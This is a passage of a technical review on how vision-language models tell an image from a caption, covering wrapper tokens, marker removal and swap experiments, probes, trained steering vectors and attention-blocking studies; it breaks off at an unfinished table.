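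*Beyond Modality Preference* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) provides figures for more models. Its questions could be answered from either source, and an added instruction specified which one the model should follow. This differs slightly from asking what a caption says, but the same calculation applies. The table shows the results for two of the paper's four collections of conflicting images and texts, MMCD and MC².

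| Model | Binding, MMCD | Bias toward the image, MMCD | Binding, MC² | Bias toward the image, MC² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.40 | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.44 | −0.55 | 0.33 | −0.22 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.34 | −0.08 | 0.27 | −0.32 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 0.09 | 0.80 | 0.09 | −0.22 |

On MMCD, LLaVA-OneVision answered from the image 94% of the time when told to use the image and 86% of the time when told to use the text. Testing only the first instruction would have made it seem to follow instructions almost perfectly. On MC², it is biased towards the text instead, and its binding is just as low. This fits the conclusion of *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) that modality preference isn't a fixed property of a model but depends on the dataset, the order of the inputs and the mix of evidence. Binding also varies, as the Qwen3-VL figures show.

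### Do wrapper tokens help?

In the 2026 study, models with image wrapper tokens had higher selectivity than models without them. Hua and colleagues present this as an association, and the two groups differ in several other ways. The families with the tokens (Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 and Gemma 3) are newer and had different training. Larger models also did better in general. The judge's errors were also uneven, and many of them involved short answers from older models without wrapper tokens.

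General ability could explain part of the difference. *MoGround* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gave seven VLMs questions that only one source could answer, then added irrelevant material from the other source and counted how often a correct answer became wrong. The more accurate a model was with one source alone, the smaller the share of correct answers it lost, with a correlation of −0.90 across models, subject areas and sources. LLaVA-1.5 was correct on 46% of the image questions in the main set, and an irrelevant caption overturned 13.6% of those correct answers. For InternVL3-8B the figures were 88% and 3.4%. Although LLaVA-OneVision has no wrapper tokens, it lost 5.9%, about the same as the two Qwen2.5-VL models (5.4% and 6.4%). These questions never named a source, so they measure resistance to distraction rather than binding.

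In the data from Pan and colleagues, LLaVA-OneVision had the lowest binding of the four models on all four collections, but general ability doesn't explain this. With only the image from MC², it was correct 86.8% of the time, the best of the four, and with only the text it was within a percentage point of the best. It could read both sources but hardly responded to an instruction to use one of them. Its low binding is what one would expect if wrapper tokens help, though its training could equally be the reason. Written markers weren't enough to fix the problem in the 2025 study, where the researchers typed "Image:" before the photo and "Caption:" before the caption and the model still leaned toward the image.

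Wrapper tokens aren't enough either. In *Grounding on Request*, Dassen, Martin and colleagues (2026) tested Gemma-3-4B, which has these tokens, on COCO-CF, a set of photos paired with texts in which one thing has been replaced. The model chose the image's answer 32% of the time without any instruction and 33.6% of the time when told to use the image. Gemma-3-12B, which scored near-perfectly, is a larger model and was tested with captions that described entirely different scenes. A model may be more likely to treat a text as a description of the photo when the text agrees with most of it.

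Dassen and colleagues also point out that a correct answer doesn't prove that the model used the requested source. Suppose an image shows a purple frog, the caption says it is green, and the model correctly answers "purple" when asked about the image. In the FLIP test, the researchers change only the frog in the image, making it orange, and check whether the answer changes to "orange". In the STAY test, they change only the caption and check whether the answer remains "purple". A model passes a test only if it answers correctly both before and after the change.

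| Instruction | Correct at first | Passed FLIP | Passed STAY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the image | 55.5% | 36.7% | 45.5% |
| Use the text | 84.8% | 78.4% | 79.9% |

These are averages over three small models and four datasets. When the image was changed, the models failed on about a third of the image questions they had first answered correctly. The models chose from fixed lists of answers, where a lucky guess is more likely than in a free description of a scene, so the gap would probably be smaller in the 2026 retrieval task.

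None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the wrapper tokens. Deleting them from a trained model's prompts shows how much the model relies on them, but it also produces a kind of prompt that was rare or absent in its training. Testing whether the tokens improve binding would require training the same model twice, with and without them, and comparing the two versions on both questions.

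## Removing and swapping the markers

In their 2026 study, Hua and colleagues ran the deletion test and a harsher test in which they swapped the markers. They used three of the study's best-performing models, each from a different family: Qwen2.5-VL-32B, Gemma-3-12B and InternVL3-14B. All three normally receive an image between wrapper tokens.

A model can't follow a cue it can't read, so the researchers also checked whether the models could use labels alone and whether image tokens differ from words when there are no labels.

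### Labels that mean nothing

For the first check, they replaced the wrapper tokens and the word "Caption:" with arbitrary labels. In the dog prompt, the model would receive "Dax:" and the image tokens, then "Wug: a person riding a horse", and then a question about one of the two labels. Nothing in the photo indicates that its label is "Dax", so the model can answer only if it has linked each label to the input that follows it.

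Qwen2.5-VL-32B and Gemma-3-12B were nearly perfect at this. InternVL3-14B did worse but stayed well above chance. A habit of describing the photo can't explain such scores, because it would give a selectivity of 0.

Language models without vision have the same ability, and researchers know more about how they do it. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, told a model that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then asked which city Bob lives in. France and Thailand are the same kind of thing, so nothing about either country links it to Bob. They propose that the model adds a tag, which they call a binding ID, to the hidden states of each name and its country. For country a in pair number k:

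hidden state = f(a) + b(k)

Here f(a) represents the country and b(k) is the tag. The name in the same pair has a matching tag, and the model finds Bob's country by matching its tag to Bob's. If this is right, swapping the two countries' tags should make the model place Alice in Bangkok. The table shows the accuracy of a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model after such swaps.

| Tags exchanged | Accuracy on the first name | Accuracy on the second name |
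|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Between the countries | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Between the names | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Making either exchange alone turns nearly every answer wrong, and making both restores the right pairs. When Feng and Steinhardt used random vectors instead, accuracy stayed at 0.97 or higher. Moving the names or countries to other positions in the sequence also changed little. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) later found a larger role for position. Across nine models, position helped to retrieve items near the beginning or end of a context but became unreliable in the middle, where other mechanisms took over.

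The Dax result shows that VLMs can do this kind of binding, but it doesn't show that they use tags to do it. A photo also makes the tags harder to look for because, as Hua and colleagues point out, it takes up hundreds of tokens, while the inputs in earlier experiments of this type took up only a few.

### Image tokens and words before any context

The second check concerns the content. Hua and colleagues compared tokens at the embedding layer, when the photo's tokens have just left the connector and the caption's have just come out of the lookup table. No attention has taken place yet, so no marker can have influenced them. From each of 200 prompts the researchers drew one image token and one caption token, and they computed cosine similarities between pairs. These are the averages over 16 combinations of model and dataset:

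| Pair of tokens | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Two image tokens | 0.325 |
| Two caption tokens | 0.101 |
| One of each | 0.020 |

The paper's main text compares 0.21 within a modality, the average of the first two rows, with 0.02 across modalities. This average hides how image tokens resemble each other a good deal more than caption tokens do. Caption tokens have little in common, as one would expect of different words.

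The averages are enough to build a rough probe. If every token vector x is scaled to length one, and w is the average image token minus the average caption token, the score w · x averages 0.325 − 0.020 = 0.305 for image tokens and 0.020 − 0.101 = −0.081 for caption tokens. These averages don't show how widely individual tokens scatter around them, but the researchers' trained probe does. It classified 99.9% of held-out tokens correctly, compared with 49.1% after they shuffled the labels.

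This separation may not be surprising, since a model can use image tokens that don't look like words. According to *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), Google kept the vision encoder frozen while training the Gemma 3 models, so the encoder's features never adapted to the language model.

The separation also appears inside the attention computation. Each token has a query vector, which represents what the token is looking for, and a key vector, which other tokens' queries are compared with. The larger the dot product of a query and a key, the more weight that token gets. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *MaLoRA*, measured how far the keys of image tokens differ from those of text tokens, using a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

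MMD² = s(image, image) + s(text, text) − 2 · s(image, text)

Here s is the average similarity of two keys from the groups named, under a chosen similarity function. The result is 0 if the two groups have the same distribution. The table gives values at decoder layer 1 for two sets of test questions, as a range where the values differ.

| Model | Image against text | Image against image | Text against text |
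|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.94–0.95 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.57–0.71 | 0.01 | 0.01–0.07 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.76 | 0.01–0.09 | 0.03–0.04 |

LLaVA-1.5 has no wrapper tokens, yet it shows the widest gap of the three, so the separation doesn't depend on them.

Zheng and colleagues argue that the gap makes models underuse images, because a model's queries, shaped mostly by training on text, match text keys better. For Hua and colleagues, the separation instead helps the model find the image. Both could be right, since tokens that stand apart may be easy to pick out when a question mentions "the image" and easy to overlook when it doesn't. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned models to narrow the gap and got better benchmark results, but their method also gave image and text tokens separate trainable adjustments, so the gain doesn't by itself show that the gap caused the problem.

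### The edited prompts and what they should do

The main experiment changes only the markers. With the dog and the horse as content, the prompts differ as follows:

| Condition | Around the dog's image tokens | Around "a person riding a horse" |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | Image wrapper tokens | "Caption:" before it |
| Arbitrary labels | "Dax:" before them | "Wug:" before it |
| Removed | Nothing | Nothing |
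| Swapped | "Caption:" before them | Image wrapper tokens |

The model gets the same questions about "the image" or "the caption" in the intact, removed and swapped conditions, and its answers are always scored by content. In the swapped prompt, an answer about the horse counts as correct for "What is in the caption?", even though "Caption:" comes before the dog. The sign of the selectivity score therefore shows which cue the model followed.

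A model that used only markers would score 1 on intact prompts, drop to 0 when it had no markers to use, and reach −1 when they pointed the wrong way. A model that used only content would score 1 in every condition. Real models may do some of each. Suppose a model follows the markers in a share m of its valid answers, follows the content in a share c, and guesses in the rest. When the markers are gone, it guesses in the share m as well. That gives:

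intact = c + m

removed = c

swapped = c − m

If this simple model holds, a positive score after the swap means that c is larger than m, so content has more influence than markers. The model can be tested because it predicts that the score after removal will be exactly halfway between the other two scores.

### What the three models did

Removing the markers lowered selectivity in all three models but left it well above 0. Swapping them didn't reverse the answers, and selectivity stayed clearly positive. Hua and colleagues conclude that the models use both cues and rely more on content when the two conflict.

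The overall score, however, averages two very different results. The models did well on questions about the image whatever happened to the markers. Without intact markers, they mostly failed to find the right source on questions about the caption, and their scores fell to roughly chance, or below chance for InternVL3-14B. The finding that content outweighs markers therefore comes from the image questions.

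Hua and colleagues attribute the difference to the limit of content cues described earlier: the caption is only one piece of text among several.

The caption scores don't fit the simple model above. If selectivity is near 0 after removal, then c is near 0, and nearly all of the good performance on intact prompts must have come from the markers. Swapping them should then push the score towards −1, but in Qwen2.5-VL-32B and Gemma-3-12B it stayed around 0. Putting "Caption:" in front of the photo did not make the models treat the photo as the caption often enough to reverse the score. A marker that helps a lot in its usual place seems to have much less effect next to the wrong kind of input.

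The same two models accepted "Dax:" in the same place almost every time, so they can probably read a typed label in front of image tokens. The difference is that "Dax" has no meaning and so can name anything, whereas "caption" already has a meaning that doesn't fit a photo. In the swap, then, the models seem to accept a label only if it suits the content, rather than weighing label and content as two independent cues.

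### "Caption", "text" and "document"

If the problem with captions is that the word "caption" doesn't identify any particular kind of token, a better word should solve it. Hua and colleagues tested this by replacing "caption" with "text" or "document" in both the marker and the question. They used the same kind of photos and sentences as before.

With intact markers, selectivity was high whether the question was about "the text", "the caption" or "the document". Removing or swapping the markers had little effect on selectivity for "the text" but reduced it a lot for the other two. The pattern was similar in all three models, except that InternVL3-14B also lost some selectivity with "the text".

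This is the best evidence in the study that models can use content in place of a marker to tell the photo from the text. A bias towards the image can't explain the result, because a model that kept describing the photo would fail the questions about the text. If the scores for two equally common questions average 0.9, neither can be lower than 0.8, since the other can't exceed 1. A high overall score therefore requires good answers to both questions, and the models gave them even with "Text:" in front of the photo and image wrapper tokens around the sentence.

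The comparison also changes how the main finding should be stated. According to the abstract, content tends to outweigh markers when modalities are "highly distinct distributionally". But the image tokens are as distinct from the words of a "text" as from the words of a "caption", because only the name differs and the words are of the same sort. The effect seems to depend on whether the name, in its usual sense, fits exactly one input in the prompt. "Image" and "text" come close to meeting that condition, while "caption" and "document" don't.

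For "document", Hua and colleagues give two possible reasons. The model may not treat one short sentence as a document unless a label identifies it as one. Or documents may be less distinct from images as a category, because they often contain pictures. The first is more convincing, since the sentences in the experiment contained no pictures. A full page of text with headings could test this. If the first explanation is right, the model should recognise an unlabelled page as a document much more easily than an unlabelled sentence.

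Captions have a different problem. A single sentence is a typical caption, but it is a caption only because it goes with a picture. The retrieval task uses sentences unrelated to the photo, which removes the best content cue for "caption". When the markers are removed too, "What is in the caption?" has no clear answer, and a person might also wonder what it refers to. Even with the markers intact, Qwen2.5-VL-32B once answered this question by explaining what a caption is. Near-chance scores on these questions may therefore result from the question being unclear rather than from a failure to tell sources apart.

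### How much the image questions prove

A high score on image questions does not by itself show that a model understands the word "image", because a model that tends to describe the photo will get these questions right with or without markers. The calculation from the retrieval task gives a rough estimate of how much this bias contributes. Suppose selectivity after removal is 0.9 for image questions and 0 for caption questions (invented figures, but consistent with the description of the results). Binding is then (0.9 + 0) / 2 = 0.45, and the bias toward the image is (0.9 − 0) / 2 = 0.45, so half of the image score would come from the bias. For InternVL3-14B, whose caption score was negative after removal, the bias would account for more than half.

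A lean alone still can't explain the results, because it would give an average of 0, and the averages were clearly positive. The "text" condition is even more direct evidence that the models respond to the name of the source. But the image scores alone don't justify the claim that VLMs have learned an especially robust link between the word "image" and image tokens.

The judge may have widened the difference in selectivity between caption and image questions. In the check on 100 answers, it usually labeled answers as being about the image when people had labeled them "neither". Answers to edited prompts may well be vaguer, which would create more opportunities for this error. Suppose a model answers 100 caption questions with 50 answers about the caption, 35 about the image and 15 about neither. Its selectivity is (50 − 35) / (50 + 35), or 0.18. If the judge assigns all 15 unclear answers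 to the image, the score falls to 0. The same error would raise the score on image questions. All 100 checked answers came from intact prompts, so how the judge treats answers to edited prompts is unknown.

### Prompts unlike anything in training

During training, image tokens normally follow the start-of-image token. The swapped prompt puts a sentence after it instead. Training gives the model no reason to learn what the token means before text, so the token may have no effect there or may disrupt how the model processes the sentence. In either case, the swap wouldn't show how a working marker's influence on the model compares with the content's.

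Two results limit this objection. The prompts with arbitrary labels also lack wrapper tokens, and Qwen2.5-VL-32B and Gemma-3-12B handled them almost perfectly, so the lack of these tokens doesn't stop either model from reading the photo. The swapped prompts with "text" are also just as odd as those with "caption" but cause little trouble, whereas general confusion would have affected both.

However, the arbitrary labels don't show whether wrapper tokens still work as a marker around words. Testing this requires a case where content can't help, such as two sentences, only one of them in image wrapper tokens, followed by "What is in the image?" If the model picks the wrapped sentence, the tokens work as a marker. If it picks either sentence equally often, they don't, and the swap never created a real conflict for words in image wrapper tokens.

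It would also help to edit one marker at a time. The experiment deletes both or exchanges both, so it can't show whether accuracy on the caption questions drops because "Caption:" is lost, because the wrapper tokens are lost, or both. The first seems most likely, because "Caption:" is the only marker that contains the word in the question. The wrapper tokens may mainly serve to separate one image from the next. *Enhancing Multi-Image Understanding through Delimiter Token Scaling* (2026) reports that accuracy on prompts with several images fell from 59.9% to 53.5% without the image delimiters, and to 53.9% with other special tokens in their place. The inputs to be told apart there are all images, so the delimiters help the model separate images from each other rather than from text.

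There is also evidence that marker positions can influence the model far more than they do in the swap. Hua and colleagues trained vectors to make models answer from the wrong source and added them to the hidden states at the markers. In Qwen2.5-VL-32B this pushed selectivity close to −1, even though the contradicting content was still present. The vectors were trained for this purpose on thousands of examples, so they don't represent ordinary markers, but the result shows that content doesn't always determine which source the model uses. The swap shows that content outweighs these particular markers when they are in the wrong place.

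### Signals that survive the edits

Deleting the wrapper tokens removes the explicit markers but may leave other signals that the software adds to image tokens. Each of the three models has a possible signal of this kind.

Qwen2.5-VL uses the three position numbers described earlier for its predecessor. *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* changes how the time number works for video but keeps the pattern for still images, so the numbers are equal for a word and usually differ for an image token. InternVL3 has a single position number, but it can advance more slowly through an image. In Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *InternVL3*, the rule is:

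next position = previous position + 1 for a text token, or + δ for an image token

During training, δ varies from image to image between 1 and 1/256. At δ = 1/16, the 256 tokens of one image tile advance the position by 16, as much as 16 words do. The user can choose δ when running the model. At δ = 1, each image token advances the position as much as a word does and the signal disappears, so whether InternVL3-14B had this cue depends on the δ used.

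In Gemma 3, the attention pattern distinguishes image tokens from text tokens. *Gemma explained* (Ji, 2025) describes how text tokens can attend only to earlier tokens, while image tokens can also attend to later tokens in the same image. The first patch of the dog photo can therefore contain information about the last patch, but the word "person" can't contain information about the later word "horse". If the software applies this rule to image tokens whether or not wrapper tokens surround them, removing the markers doesn't remove the difference.

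The finding that the models can do without markers still stands, but "content" is a doubtful name for what they use instead. The probe shows that the vectors alone are enough to separate images from words, but a model with several sufficient cues may use any of them. One could find out which by keeping the vectors fixed and changing the other signals, for example by numbering Qwen's image tokens like words or by making Gemma process an image strictly from first token to last. Feng and Steinhardt altered position information in a similar way to show that their model's binding didn't depend on it. Such changes would also disturb how the model processes the image, so the test would need to check that the model can still describe the image when nothing else is in the prompt.

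### Three open models from 2025

The results come from three models that Hua and colleagues selected because they did well with intact markers. Weaker models may behave differently. LLaVA-1.5 or LLaVA-OneVision would be a useful comparison because they have no image wrapper tokens, so the experiment would only involve deleting or moving the word "Caption:".

InternVL3-14B differed even from the other two. It was worse with arbitrary labels, fell below chance on caption questions and lost some selectivity with "text". Its training may be part of the reason. Zhu and colleagues started from a pre-trained vision encoder and a pre-trained language model, then trained all the parts together on multimodal data and plain text, whereas many developers add vision in several stages and freeze some of the parts. But only one model was trained this way, and the families differ in many other respects,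 so it is impossible to tell whether training explains the results.

No replication on models released in 2026 seems to have appeared, and newer designs could change the balance between the cues. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes new vision encoders that turn an image into at most 70 to 1,120 tokens, depending on the setting, where Gemma 3 always used 256. Researchers could therefore vary the amount of image content between two markers within one model, which might show whether content is so strong because there are so many image tokens. The report also lists a "unified" 12-billion-parameter version as an exception to its description of the encoders. How far image tokens lie from words depends on how a model produces them, so the cosines and the probe would need measuring again for each new design. Closed models such as GPT-6 Astra are harder to test, because outside researchers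 can retype "Caption:" but usually can't remove the tokens that the provider's software puts around an image.

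## How markers change the tokens they enclose

Without markers, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, Gemma-3-12B and InternVL3-14B did no better than chance on questions about the caption, so the word "Caption:" must help when it precedes the caption. The model could find "Caption:" when it processes the question and take the words after it. Or the marker may already have changed the hidden states of "a person riding a horse" so that they identify these words as the caption.

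Attention makes the second possible. The information that token q gets from the tokens before it is a weighted sum:

update(q) = Σ p(q, i) · v(i)

Here v(i) is a vector computed from token i, and p(q, i) is its weight. If the marker "Caption:" has a similar weight for every word of the caption, its term in the sum adds roughly the same vector to each word, whatever the word means. That vector could then serve as a tag, like the ones Feng and Steinhardt proposed for names and countries. *Enhancing Multi-Image Understanding through Delimiter Token Scaling* reports that, in prompts with three images, the term from the third image's delimiter was about 15 and 30 times as large for that image's tokens as the terms from the other two delimiters.

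Only a marker that comes before its content can do this, so the end-of-image token can't tag the image.

### Freezing the content and deleting the markers

Hua and colleagues tested whether markers leave a trace in the content tokens. With the dog prompt, their freeze-remove experiment would go like this:

1. Run the model on the intact prompt and save the hidden states of the dog's image tokens and of the words "a person riding a horse".
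2. Delete the wrapper tokens and "Caption:" and run the model again.
3. During this second run, put the saved hidden states back in the places of the photo and the caption, and keep them fixed.
4. Let the model compute the rest, including the hidden states of the question, and answer.

The second prompt has no markers. If the model does better on it than when the markers are simply removed, the improvement must come from how the markers changed the content tokens.

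Selectivity partly recovered, mostly on questions about the caption, since there was little to recover on questions about the image. In Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B, caption selectivity rose from near chance to about 0.6, so the share of valid answers that came from the caption rose from about half to 80%. The effect was weaker in InternVL3-14B, where the saved states partly offset the model's tendency to answer caption questions by describing the photo.

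With intact markers, the first two models had scored close to 1, so the saved states restored more than half of the score lost to deletion. The rest may depend on the marker's own position, since the word "caption" in the question can match the earlier "Caption:" directly, and freeze-remove prevents that match. The two contributions need not add up to the full loss, because a model that can use both the saved states and the direct match may rely mostly on one of them.

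The experiment also doesn't show which marker left the trace. If the photo comes first, the caption follows the start-of-image token, the end-of-image token and "Caption:", and any of them could have changed its hidden states. If the caption comes first, only "Caption:" precedes it. A recovery in that order would be clearer evidence about the effect of "Caption:" itself, but the selectivity scores average over both orders.

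A harder test would save the hidden states from a swapped prompt, where "Caption:" precedes the image of the dog. If the marker leaves the same trace on any content, the dog's image tokens should carry it, and the model should describe the dog when asked about the caption. I suspect it rarely would, because the swap had so little effect. If it doesn't, the trace depends on the content as well as the marker.

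### Vectors trained to produce the wrong source

In a second experiment, Hua and colleagues looked for changes to the hidden states that would make a model answer from the wrong source. They added one vector to the photo's part of the prompt and another to the caption's:

new hidden state = old hidden state + δ

The vectors were added to either the markers or the content tokens, always at a single layer. They started at zero, and the model's weights stayed fixed.

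The researchers trained the vectors on the model's own answers. For the dog prompt, they would first ask "What is in the caption?" without intervening and record the answer about the horse. Then they would ask "What is in the image?" and adjust the two vectors to make the recorded answer more likely. They also trained in the opposite direction. They used 4,000 MSCOCO examples, repeated the training at several depths with three random seeds, and tested the result on 100 new examples.

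| Model | Selectivity with vectors on the markers | Selectivity with vectors on the content | In later layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | Close to −1 over a broad range of layers | Below 0 in early and middle layers | The effect weakens |
| InternVL3-14B | Far below 0 in early and middle layers | Also far below 0, but usually less so in the earliest layers | Selectivity is positive again |
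| Gemma-3-12B | Below 0 in early layers | Lower than normal, but less consistently | No effect from the middle layers on |

Confusion alone can't produce a score near −1, and neither can a general push towards captions if the same two vectors are in place for both questions.

Hua and colleagues take the weaker effect in later layers as a sign that source information matters most in the early and middle layers. But part of the decline follows from the architecture. A vector on a marker can influence the answer only if attention in later layers carries it to the position where the model answers. This can't happen after the last layer's attention, so the effect must eventually disappear in any model. The depth at which it disappears is more informative. In Gemma-3-12B, the effect disappeared by the middle layers, with many layers of attention remaining, which suggests that the model had already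 linked the question to one of the sources.

Each control was a single vector trained at either the first or the last token of the prompt. These vectors also caused many wrong-source answers in Qwen2.5-VL-32B and InternVL3-14B, especially in the earlier layers, and fewer in Gemma-3-12B. Vectors on the markers had the strongest effect in all three models at most depths. But the markers had two vectors in two parts of the prompt, while each control had only one. Two vectors on two ordinary words would be a fairer comparison.

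### What the altered answers look like

The answers are often in broken English. When asked about a photo of a plate of food, Qwen2.5-VL-32B replied "Two with arrows pointing each other det." and then repeated part of the question. The caption was about two detour signs with arrows, so the model had used the wrong source and had also lost some of its ability to write a sentence. Hua and colleagues suggest that the vectors disturb hidden states that the model needs for fluent text.

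The vectors therefore do more than exchange the labels "image" and "caption". The judge also had to score fragments. When asked about a photo of three women in front of a banner, Gemma-3-12B first produced fragments of a caption about a white kitchen, then fragments about three people standing and a banner. The judge counted this as an answer from the caption, although it mixed both sources.

Hua and colleagues print 12 altered answers for vectors on the markers and 12 for vectors on the content, all at the shallowest depth. The judge assigned all 12 marker answers to the wrong source. It assigned eight of the content answers to the wrong source and four to neither, including "A of with a of and a of." These examples aren't a random sample, but they suggest one reason why vectors on the markers work better. A vector on the content alters the tokens the model has to describe, whereas a vector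 on a marker doesn't change them directly. Selectivity can't show this kind of damage, but valid-response rates for each depth would.

### Why trained vectors succeed where the swap failed

When the markers were swapped, the answers followed the content, yet the marker positions were the most effective place to insert a trained vector that reversed the answers. These results are compatible because swapping tests only the effect of existing markers in the wrong place, while training searches for any vector there that would reverse the answer.

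At the embedding layer, the swap is roughly one of the options in that search. Turning a start-of-image token into the word "Caption" amounts to adding the difference between their embeddings:

δ(swap) = e("Caption") − e(start of image)

The match is only rough because the markers have different numbers of tokens. But if this vector had been the best one, training could have produced a vector close to it. A well-trained vector should therefore do at least about as well as the swap, so its greater success is not evidence that ordinary markers are stronger than they seemed.

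Success at a position also doesn't prove that the model normally keeps the relevant information there. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) trained edits to make a language model, Alpaca-7B, answer more truthfully. They first edited the 16 of its 1,024 attention heads that a probe had identified as best at telling true answers from false ones, and this worked about as well as fine-tuning the whole model. Edits trained for 16 randomly chosen heads were often just as effective. Editing a single head was enough for five of the 24 heads they tried. An earlier paper, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), had already warned that a successful edit doesn't show that its location was necessary or the best choice.

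The first-token and last-token controls partly address this objection, since intervening at those positions worked less well. Hua and colleagues also say they aimed to find where intervention is most effective, not to isolate a direction that encodes the source. Still, they conclude that the marker positions carry source information that matters for the model's answers. The drop in caption selectivity after deletion supports that conclusion better than the trained vectors do, because it doesn't depend on a search for the most disruptive change.

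Trained vectors can also put a model into states that it never reaches on its own. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that common interventions often do this. The change is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers, but it can also activate pathways that ordinary inputs don't, and the model may then use those pathways to produce the expected answer.

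Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how easily training finds such routes. They planted hidden pathways in four language models and made sure that none of the ordinary test prompts activated them. They then trained interventions to switch each model's choice between "he" and "she". For the three most easily detected kinds of pathway, 81% to 100% of the successful interventions worked mostly through the planted pathway.

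Liu and Chen found almost no sign of abnormal routes in unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models (at most 0.8% of successes). But in unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, a text-only relative of Qwen2.5-VL, about 30% of successes on a grammar task were suspect. They deliberately restricted that search to avoid the directions the model normally uses, so the figure isn't an estimate for the vectors of Hua and colleagues. Still, the broken English suggests that those vectors also pushed the models out of their normal range. One could test this by limiting changes to the size and directions of the natural differences between markers, then measuring how far selectivity still falls.

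### When the end marker carries the picture

The end-of-image token can't tag the image, but it can collect information from it, and in some models it passes much of the image information on to the text. *The Narrow Gate* (Serra, Ortu et al., 2024) compared six VLMs. Two, Chameleon and Emu3, learned from images and text together from the start and can generate both. The other four build on pre-trained language models.

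The researchers blocked attention from the text to the end-of-image token, or to all the image tokens before it, and measured how well the models still answered questions and wrote captions. Higher scores are better, and the two tasks use different scales.

| Model | Questions: normal | End token blocked | Image tokens blocked | Captions: normal | End token blocked | Image tokens blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
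| Chameleon-7B | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| Emu3 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| Pixtral-12B | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.01 |

Chameleon could hardly write a caption when the end token was blocked, and did better when the image tokens themselves were blocked instead. Serra and colleagues describe Emu3 in the same terms, but its results are less clear. Its captions depended mostly on the end token, while its answers to questions suffered more when the image tokens were blocked. Blocking the end token made almost no difference in the other four models, Pixtral, Janus, VILA-U and LLaVA-OneVision, though LLaVA-OneVision is a doubtful case because Hua and colleagues list it as having no image wrapper tokens.

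Serra and colleagues also replaced the end token's hidden state with one from a photo of a different animal and had the model complete the sentence "This animal is a". The other animal became the more likely answer in about 90% of cases in Chameleon and 75% in Emu3, but the replacement had no measurable effect in LLaVA-OneVision. Because the new hidden state came from a real photo, this result is better evidence than one from a trained vector, which is found by search, that the end token normally carries information about which animal is shown. The combination of hidden states is still unnatural, because the image tokens continue to show the first animal.

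High attention alone would have been a misleading sign of which token carried the image's content. In Chameleon's middle and final layers, the last image token received 66–86% of the text's attention to the image, but its hidden state contained almost no information about which animal the photo showed. Blocking that token also harmed performance much less than blocking the end token.

After Serra and colleagues fine-tuned Chameleon and Emu3 on 15,000 examples with the end token hidden from the text, both models did nearly as well without the token as with it. They attribute the models' original dependence on the token to the combination of training from scratch on text and images, learning to generate images, and using an encoder that represents local visual detail rather than meaning. Image generation alone isn't enough to cause the dependence, since Janus and VILA-U also generate images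 but don't depend on the token. The other causes are hard to separate because only two model families show the effect.

The three models in the marker experiments produce only text, and Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 build on pre-trained language models, so in those two, information from the picture probably reaches the answer through many image tokens. Gemma 3 is less certain because, according to its technical report, Google pre-trained it on images and text together. If the information is spread over many tokens, that would explain why the models could still describe the photo after losing their wrapper tokens. In Chameleon, the end token collects information from the image tokens, so deleting it would remove both a marker and much of the information about the picture, and it would be unclear which loss had caused a drop in selectivity. Freeze-remove would have the same problem, because it restores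 the image tokens but not the information the end token had collected from them.

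## How the model selects the source it was asked about

The freeze-remove experiment showed that markers leave a trace in the content they mark. This trace helps only if the model selects the caption when asked about it, and models often don't. In a 2025 study, Hua and colleagues tested three possible reasons why a model might describe the dog when asked about the caption. The model may have lost the caption's content, it may have failed to detect that the photo and the caption disagree, or it may have kept the content and detected the conflict but not adjusted its hidden states to the request. They settle on the third explanation. The evidence that models keep and compare both sources is stronger than the evidence about how they choose between them.

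### Both sources survive in the hidden states

Hua and colleagues trained two linear probes on hidden states from conflicting prompts, one to recover the photo's label and one to recover the caption's. On Pascal VOC, both probes were very accurate after the early layers in all four models, whichever source the question named. Two of these models, InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision, tend to answer caption questions from the photo, so their hidden states encoded the caption's label even though they often failed to report it.

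The probes also show that the models' hidden states encode where each label came from. If the hidden states contained "dog" and "horse" but not which of the two was in the photo, a probe for the photo's label would have to guess between them and would be right only about half the time.

Another probe learned to tell conflicting pairs from matching ones. Its accuracy rose through the layers to nearly 100% at the end, peaking later than the label probes did. That order makes sense because a model needs both labels before it can compare them.

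A probe could also score well by memorising which labels clash. To check this, the researchers divided the labels into three groups, trained the probe on two and tested it on the third. In the middle layers, the probe did as well on new labels as on familiar ones. In early layers, it did badly on pairs that combined a familiar label with a new one, starting at 0% correct. These pairs all conflict, but the probe classified them as matching. Hua and colleagues suspect this happened because the test set contained no matching pairs, but a probe classifies each pair separately, so the make-up of the set can't be the whole reason. The failure is less of a problem for the claim about later layers, where the model has had more chance to compare its sources.

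These results count against the first two explanations, because a model hasn't lost information that a weighted sum can still extract. They don't show whether the model uses that information, as Hua and colleagues acknowledge for the conflict probe.

### Which source dominates

A hidden state can contain both labels even when one has much more influence on its overall position. To measure this, Hua and colleagues grouped the hidden states with K-means, which sorts vectors into a chosen number of clusters so that each vector lies close to its cluster's average. K-means doesn't use the labels, so if prompts with the same photo label end up in the same cluster, the photo dominates the hidden states.

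With the three labels dog, horse and cat, there are six conflicting pairs. Suppose K-means sorts them by photo:

| Cluster | Photo | Captions |
|---|---|---|
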